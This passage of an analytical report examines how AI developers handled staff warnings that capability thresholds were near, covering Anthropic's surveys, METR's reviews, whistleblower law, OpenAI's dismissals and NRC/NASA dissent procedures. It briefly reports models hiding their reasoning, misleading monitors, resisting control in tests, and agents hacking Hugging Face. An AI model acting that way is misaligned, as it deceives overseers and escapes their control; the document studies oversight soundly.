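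Evaluators should rely less on the past than the analysts of 1962 did when they used the Soviet Union's earlier caution to predict what it would do. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025. At that rate they grow more than sixfold in a year, so finding that last year's model lacked a dangerous capability is weak evidence that this year's model lacks it. Colleagues who reject a warning because "we tested for that last time" should have to show that the earlier result still applies.

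An intelligence analyst may have to ask colleagues to trust a source whose identity must stay secret. A dissenter on an AI evaluation team rarely has a good reason to ask for such trust, because they can usually show everyone the transcript. If company rules prevent some members from seeing it, the team should treat those members' estimates as less informed and, where possible, have someone with access check the dissenter's reading.

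## What have AI developers done with staff judgements that a danger threshold was near?

When a company's tests can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, it can still ask staff who use the model every day for their judgement. Anthropic did this in early 2026, and some of them thought a threshold might be near. METR later reviewed how Anthropic had handled their answers and published its criticisms, which makes this the best-documented case of its kind.

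### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to do AI researchers' work could help build stronger models faster than people can make them safe. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

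The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of 16 people chose the most reassuring answer available, "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%.

Anthropic then sent direct messages to the five to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with the other eleven. It said the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had come to think less of the model's abilities on reflection. In the Risk Report, it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

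One of the five had never directly said so, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but it would mean the person had not answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought it would be more accurate to report that one participant did not answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to make this correction, so it wrote a second version of its review without the objection. METR published both versions and advises readers to use the first.

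Anthropic had good reason to question the five. Someone who gives an alarming answer may know something the others don't, or may have misread the question, and asking is the quickest way to find out. But the other employees could have misread it too. Suppose three of the five worried employees had misread the question and would switch to "unlikely", while two of the eleven others had also misread it and would switch the other way. Checking everyone would leave four worried employees, while checking only the five would leave two.

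METR was also concerned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had received only summaries of the exchanges. It classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue.

### What else was wrong with the survey

METR was more troubled by the answer options. An employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%, so the survey couldn't distinguish 16 people who held the first view from 16 who held the second. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low, which only the 1% estimates would have supported.

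METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well. Its randomised trials of AI coding tools had made it sceptical of people's reports about their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed how much more it could do with better elicitation.

The wording of the form may also have encouraged low answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter level of safeguards at stake, and staff were told that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these issues and the small sample minor. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers had thought the threshold was near, a random sample of 16 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. But asking more people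 would not have helped much as long as the lowest answer option covered everything from 0% to 50%.

A more basic problem was that Anthropic could have missed the danger even if all 16 employees had answered correctly. METR described a model that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses all the results while people choose the direction of the research. Such a model could speed up AI progress enormously without automating research completely. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before they automated, say, weapons research. METR thought this assumption was probably true but wanted an argument for it.

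Anthropic also left out a qualifier when it described the result in its report: the survey question was about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. An employee might have answered "unlikely" because they doubted that small changes would be enough, while believing that a determined effort would succeed. Readers of the report would have thought that this employee expected a determined effort to fail too.

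METR suggested letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also wanted neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. It recommended tracking signs that might appear before staff opinion changes, such as more efficient training methods or spending on the various inputs to AI research.

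### Right for reasons that came later

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic privately gave it some further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR still relied heavily on its own measurements and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

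Months of public use can show that a release was safe, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6. If the model had been dangerous, the evidence would have come from harm to the public. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but not how the company reached it. The employees who gave the alarming answers may well have been mistaken, but the survey was too crude to establish that.

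### Raw answers about Claude Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees and published their first answers in the system card. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

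The two documents' counts of worried employees, none for Opus 4.6 and five for Mythos Preview, are not directly comparable, because the Opus 4.6 count was taken after a follow-up and the Mythos Preview survey had no follow-up. If the one and the four were different people, the first answers hardly changed, from 5 out of 16 for Opus 4.6 to 5 out of 18 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have avoided this confusion by printing both the first and the final answers each time.

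Printing the raw figures was still an improvement, because leaders and outsiders could see that one person thought the model had already reached the level in question. But they couldn't tell why that employee thought so. The employee might have watched the model do a month of a junior colleague's work in a day, or might have underestimated junior colleagues. In the first case, the rest of the staff had something to learn, but they could only have learned it by talking to that employee.

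Anthropic had some reason to expect enthusiasm to fade. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When colleagues looked into these claims, they found that the contributions were real but smaller than first reported, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had carried out a plan that a person had given it.

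This is fair evidence that people overrate a new model at first. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had concentrated on positive claims, so its checks could find contributions that people had overrated but not ones that everybody had missed, such as an idea that a researcher got from the model and now remembers as their own.

Employees also reported in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the survey mostly captured "vibes" and did not correspond to any clear measure of productivity. Anthropic seemed to think that AI progress would double only when the reported gain was about ten times larger, or fortyfold. Redwood compared this with a public model from the AI Futures Project, which by Redwood's reading required something like an eightfold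 speed-up in researchers' work for the same doubling. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it in private.

### A different question by August

Little separates two grades on a scale without numbers, as the system card for Claude Mythos 5 shows. Anthropic (2026) at first rated the model's alignment risk (the risk of harm from the model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. On 25 June it changed the summary to match the body. In August it raised its estimate to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted that "very low", "low" and "medium" had strict definitions.

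The August 2026 Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. This time Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, which measures how many problems a model can trace to their cause. The problems are ones Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding any that Mythos Preview solved reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

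A dissenter can challenge a CoBench result more easily than a survey result. An employee who thinks 62.8% understates Model 2's ability can give the model better tools and rerun it on the problems it failed. If its score rises to 80%, colleagues will have to justify the original set-up.

Anthropic still heard from its staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, substantial numbers of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, the company had taken an answer like that seriously enough to message the person who gave it. By August, such an answer was no longer directly relevant to the threshold, because the threshold had changed.

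Anthropic had written the February survey for a level it introduced in 2025, at which a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research crossed in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

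The policy illustrates doubling with the example of a field where more computing power and better methods together multiply effective scale by 9 each year. At double speed, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) a year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not achieve this, since researchers may still have to wait for computers.

In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the pace of progress should be compared with its earlier pace, rather than with what it would have been without AI. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools kept it steady, the threshold has not been crossed, even though AI has doubled the speed. Anthropic reasons that the trend may simply continue if the two forces keep cancelling out, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. It admits that this has been hard to define.

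That is a reasonable argument, and a company should be able to improve a badly drawn threshold. But each revision can make a minority view irrelevant without anyone refuting it. An employee who thought in February that Opus 4.6 could replace a new recruit was saying that Anthropic had reached its threshold, but thinking the same of Model 2 in August no longer meant that. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the danger is obvious. He would prefer them to follow the original wording even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions.

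SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic also stated that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of the severe effects it feared from automated research. It did not say how much its staff disagreed.

### METR's second opinion

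METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

These two findings are compatible, because Anthropic treats a doubling of progress as an early warning. It is most worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research so much that effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. Anthropic still plans to have finished ambitious security projects, and to be keeping central logs of all its critical AI development, by the time its models cross the early-warning threshold. An employee who argues that they have already crossed it is therefore also arguing that this work is late.

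Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. After reading her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She was not necessarily contradicting the review, because it covered the models of July and her colleagues' report described the pace of progress in October. She could also state her view publicly under her own name.

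Estimates of the speed-up were rising quickly. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz recounts, and at about 1.7 in the card for a smaller Haiku model. About six weeks after the Opus 5.5 card, METR's estimate was 1.9 once it included the latest internal models. In November Anthropic still judged that Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the threshold, the conclusion Mowshowitz rejected.

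METR also had new figures from staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model, who said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, so they are no more rigorous than the survey that Redwood criticised.

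Even so, they cast doubt on the fortyfold rule. If METR is right, progress had roughly doubled when staff were reporting a twelvefold gain, so a company that waited for a fortyfold gain would have noticed the doubling too late. The comparison is rough because the polls differed and AI was not the only cause of the speed-up. Rodriguez gives METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it. But the comparison suggests that a company planning to convert staff opinions into a forecast should publish its conversion rule in advance, so that someone can check it later.

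### Who decides, and what reaches them

Under Anthropic's policy, its specialists draft each Risk Report and then ask colleagues for comprehensive feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

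A written objection should therefore reach Anthropic's board. OpenAI's framework guarantees less to a member of its Safety Advisory Group who disagrees with the rest. But at Anthropic the objection arrives after the two executives have decided, and the board and the trust have to approve a report only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

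The policy does not specify what form the feedback must take. Whoever assembles it could pass on every comment with its author's name and probability estimate, or reduce fifty comments to a page on which one person's warning becomes "some reviewers had concerns". Anthropic does not have to publish any of the staff's feedback, although in August it published a review in which its own model, Claude, criticised its misalignment assessment.

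Until July, all Anthropic employees with regular clearance could read the unredacted reports. Now the company promises unredacted access to at least 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Its stated reasons are that some of the evidence is very sensitive and that the company is growing. Those are real concerns, but employees can't notice that a piece of evidence conflicts with something they know if it has been redacted from their version.

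Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed it. If a few people at the company think it has and most think it hasn't, those few cannot use the rule to get an outside opinion, even though their disagreement is the kind that most needs one. The trust can request a review at any time, which offers a way around the problem. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time. METR examined that report because Anthropic asked it to.

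Employees also have less time to object before the company starts using a new model internally. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's review at that stage is much shorter and consists mostly of discussions among key people, who must rely largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. Anthropic at first allowed only limited use of Model 2, in parts of the company with better controls. This would at least have given worried employees a chance to observe the model there before its use spread.

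### Reviewers with their own page

Anthropic tried a more open arrangement in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe, and found it very low but not negligible. Their colleagues Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review under their own names. METR then published an outside assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic released both reviews with the report.

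This comes close to a recorded dissent. Reviewers with their own document don't need to negotiate each sentence with the people they are criticising. However, this was an easy trial. METR agreed with the overall assessment, and Anthropic (2025) explained that no decision under its policy depended on the report, because Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold. The trial did not test how the arrangement would work with two named employees arguing against a release.

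METR has disclosed that it reviewed the February report under a nondisclosure agreement, and that Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic used neither power, but a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. METR wants to limit such powers to redaction in future. Anthropic's policy now promises formal external reviewers that they may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company treated them.

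Redaction can itself be a serious limit. For the work it published in November, METR was allowed to reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this right to list the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

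In September 2026 Anthropic announced a plan that might help keep minority warnings alive. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last measure resembles METR's earlier suggestion to track spending on research inputs. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A dissenting employee would then have colleagues who had seen the same data and did not depend on Anthropic for promotion.

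### Other developers

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety tests, having planned to release it in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. These tests concern what a model tends to do, whereas Anthropic's surveys were about what a model could do.

The decision shows that safety staff at OpenAI can stop a planned release when they have test results to support them. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if one or two people had only a suspicion. The public account of GPT-6.1 Astra does not reveal whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed or, if so, in which direction.

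METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside their control. METR was studying what the agents might do, not how staff settle disagreements about a threshold. But it now has working relations with all four developers, and could ask each of them how many employees at first thought a threshold was near and what the company did with their answers, as it has already examined at Anthropic.

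## Can an evaluator who disagrees speak up safely?

Companies and legislators have written most of their protections for people who report broken rules, but most minority warnings are disagreements about a technical judgement. If a company skips a test its own rules require, an evaluator can report it and an investigator can check whether it happened. But if the company runs every test properly, and one evaluator puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 30% while everyone else says 3%, there may be no wrongdoing to report.

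A company can still break a rule in how it handles a disagreement. If it promises to send staff objections to its board and a manager deletes one, the evaluator can complain about the deletion without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

### Complaint channels inside the companies

Anthropic has a policy that protects staff from retaliation if they think the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy and report it. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Under an earlier version, employees could report anonymously from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and log back in with a random password to exchange messages. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the employee did not trust that officer.

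A warning is especially hard to make anonymously when only one person saw the evidence for it. If a single engineer watched the model nearly finish the hardest step of a task, describing that run would identify the engineer.

Anthropic's policy is also about noncompliance. An evaluator who thinks colleagues followed every rule but reached the wrong answer has no violation to report, and would have to raise the disagreement in staff comments on a draft Risk Report.

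OpenAI handles the two kinds of complaint separately. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, all of whom can use an anonymous "Integrity Line". Anyone who reports misconduct should hear back within two business days and normally get an update within 30 days. The company checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews those involved.

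"AI Safety Concerns", which include new risks from a model's capabilities, go through a looser process. Compliance staff consult experts and can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. OpenAI tells the person who raised the concern when the review has ended, but warns that good-faith disagreements may not be resolved to that person's satisfaction.

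On paper, this policy protects evaluators who disagree about an estimate. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that a safety concern should "be further addressed", and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. However, the reviewers check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether the decision was correct. An evaluator has a good case if they can show that the advisory group never saw an important transcript, but if they think the group saw it and gave it too little weight, they will probably be told that the decision stands. This is understandable, because a compliance office is in no position to judge a model's abilities, but it leaves the disagreement unresolved.

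Employees may also be unable to enforce these promises. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that internal policies create no legal rights unless explicitly worded to do so, and that US technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier. If 95% of whistleblowers go to their employer first, and employers retaliate against internal and external reporters equally often, internal reporters will make up 95% of the cases.

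### Whom the law protects

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In an open letter that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The law protected people who reported illegal acts, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

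Legislators have since tried to fill that gap. The table compares California's SB 53, the European Union's whistleblower directive and a bill before the US Congress.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force, and applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Pending |
| Who can report a danger | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
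| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and some colleagues |
| Does it cover a danger when nobody has broken a rule? | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Not by itself | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately |

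SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to the text published by FindLaw, if an employee shows that illegal retaliation probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

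The employee does not have to be right or have colleagues who agree, and the law sets no minimum probability. An evaluator with a 30% estimate and a transcript of the model completing the hardest step might well have reasonable cause. A 4% estimate based on a hunch would be much harder to defend.

The danger must also count as a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Under the interpretation in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law excludes attacks that a human directs, however large, so it might not cover a warning that a model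 could attack a company with a skilled person's help.

LawAI thinks the whistleblower protections in California's new AI safety law probably cover most employees who work on AI safety, although a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. Early drafts included contractors, board members and corporate officers, but a final amendment removed them, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

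Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. But an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, and needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under that section if the company punished them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

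Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of the law itself, such as a large developer's materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If a company falsely wrote in a public risk report that no evaluator had dissented, its staff might have grounds to report that. The section on catastrophic risk doesn't help an evaluator who only thinks that colleagues are exaggerating a danger, because that evaluator has no danger to report.

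The EU directive protects people who reasonably believe that someone has breached certain EU laws, and since August 2026 the AI Act has been one of them. OpenAI accepts in the European appendix to its policy that the directive protects good-faith reports even when it is unclear whether the company has complied. Disagreeing about a model's ability is not in itself reporting a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an evaluator could argue that refusing to run an important test breaches that duty. This would be harder to argue if the company had run the test and the evaluator only disagreed with its interpretation of the result.

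The pending US bill, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would come closest to protecting a good-faith disagreement about an estimate. It counts any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" as a violation, and protects people who reasonably believe such a failure has occurred, even if they tell only their manager. An employee who won a case would get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. A company could still argue that it responded appropriately by running the dissenter's test and finding nothing. The bill had not passed by 5 November 2026, when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley had tried to speed it through in late September.

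Neither SB 53 nor the bill lists independent evaluators such as METR among the people an employee can safely tell. A dispute at OpenAI that autumn centred on contact with outside evaluators.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company was looking for the source of a leak about the internal design of its models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of passing secrets to the news site The Information. They found that some of the three had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

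All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had also warned colleagues about new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Balesni said he had discussed a proposal on this with a board member and an executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

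The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the hack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

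OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote in a statement printed by Financial Express that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

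Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an investigation, that they had raised safety concerns, and that their contact with outsiders was part of the case against at least some of them. OpenAI has not published its evidence or said what information they mishandled. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking secrets. No public evidence proves who gave The Information its story or whether the researchers' criticism influenced the decision to dismiss them.

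OpenAI's account has some support in its January policy, which lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. But Korbak said that disappearing messages were basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and the researchers wrote in their letter that staff worked out procedures as the Hugging Face investigation went along. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work. If it usually only warned them, the researchers' account would be more plausible.

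Their earlier public criticism fits either account. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI may have objected only to the handling of information, lost patience with the criticism, or acted for both reasons.

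In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that this discourages other employees from speaking up.

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in the dispute, and his report is second-hand. Still, such fear could silence evaluators even if OpenAI's decision was justified, as it may have silenced the analysts at US Central Command. Because the dispute was about leaks and contact with outsiders, the case is weaker evidence of what would happen to an evaluator who only gave an unpopular estimate in an internal meeting.

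### Anonymous warnings in the press

In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. As retold in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, they described models that had hidden how they reached answers or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them, and that had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

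OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Axios had two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to have been relying on one disgruntled employee. But two dozen people are a small part of the two companies' staff, and reporters looking for worried employees will tend to find them. Readers also can't tell which models each source had used or how likely they thought serious harm was. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, but their anonymity makes their claims harder to test.

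### Engineers who can disagree on the record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. They don't have to accuse anyone of misconduct. The employee describes the prevailing view, their own view and what might happen if the agency ignores it. A panel studies the issue and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the employee suggests. The employee can appeal the decision to the agency's highest officials. Under a separate "non-concurrence" procedure, staff can object to a document before the agency issues it.

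In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant was not meeting the terms of its licence. He wanted it shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand the shaking. A panel disagreed with him and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, but colleagues who had not made the original decision had to examine his argument and answer it in writing. OpenAI does not promise an independent panel or an appeal in its process for safety concerns.

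NRC employees file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. They may settle most disagreements informally, but some staff have said in the agency's own surveys that they fear damage to their careers. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical fault petitioned the agency as private citizens, using a procedure open to anyone, instead of filing an opinion.

NASA reformed its procedures after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers worried that a piece of foam had damaged the wing, and they asked for pictures from outside NASA. Managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strong protest email but never sent it. The accident investigators found that the burden had been on engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

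Under NASA's later rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down together which facts they agree on, where they disagree and why, and what each recommends. They take the dissent to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's administrator. NASA also gave its engineering and safety authorities funding and a chain of command separate from the projects they check.

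In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded their objections to launching the shuttle Discovery before engineers had fixed a further problem with foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove they had overestimated the risk. They kept their jobs, and the record showed exactly what they had objected to. But, like McCone at the CIA, they were senior officials, so their experience doesn't show how a junior colleague would have fared.

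NASA's procedure suits AI testing better than the NRC's because two evaluators can write a joint statement in an afternoon, while a panel may need months. However, neither agency faces pressure from competitors who could release a similar product within a week.

### What confidentiality should cover

Employers have good reasons to keep some of what evaluators know secret. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and cites national security as a reason to forbid the latter. The information can also be dangerous. For example, publishing transcripts of Astra using the unknown software flaws it found in testing would give attackers instructions. Even a leak about a model's design could do harm. After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

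Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to find out whether someone leaked such information. They also erase records that might clear an innocent employee.

These are reasons to control transcripts, exploits and designs, but not to hide from directors or regulators that one evaluator puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 30%, since that figure alone would not help an attacker. OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to outside authorities without telling the company first. But an authority would need the evidence behind the figure to judge it, and LawAI warns that California's offices still need access to experts who can assess such risks. SB 53 also sets no confidentiality requirements for reports to the attorney general.

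Outside evaluators have relevant expertise, and companies can agree in advance on what staff may tell them. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. Staff can follow a list like that more easily than a general warning about sensitive information.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Its terms with one of them, Apollo Research, let OpenAI ask for confidential details to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further restriction that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An OpenAI evaluator's warning could therefore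 appear in a public report if it rests on a run that Apollo has the access to repeat, but a warning based on the evaluator's impression of how close the model came to succeeding would become public only with OpenAI's agreement.

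## How should an evaluator and a team carry a minority warning forward?

An evaluator who can speak up safely still has to persuade colleagues to spend time on a claim that most of them think is false. The procedure below lets a team test such a claim in the time it can spare, and then act on it or drop it. Nobody has tried the whole procedure on an AI evaluation team. In the table, "tested" means researchers have studied the step in some kind of group, "used" means organisations or researchers follow it without having shown that it improves their judgements, and "proposed" means neither.

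| Step | Who takes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write a claim that could be wrong, with a probability and its assumptions | Evaluator | Used in forecasting tournaments |
| Name a result on which the two sides differ, and ask for that test | Evaluator | Tested in one study of AI risk, which changed few minds |
| Say beforehand what would change one's mind | Evaluator | Used by scientists who register their plans before a study |
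| Keep the claim about ability apart from any demand for action | Evaluator | Proposed |
| Collect written estimates before discussion | Team | Tested on small groups, mostly of students |
| Print every estimate | Team | Used by Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview |
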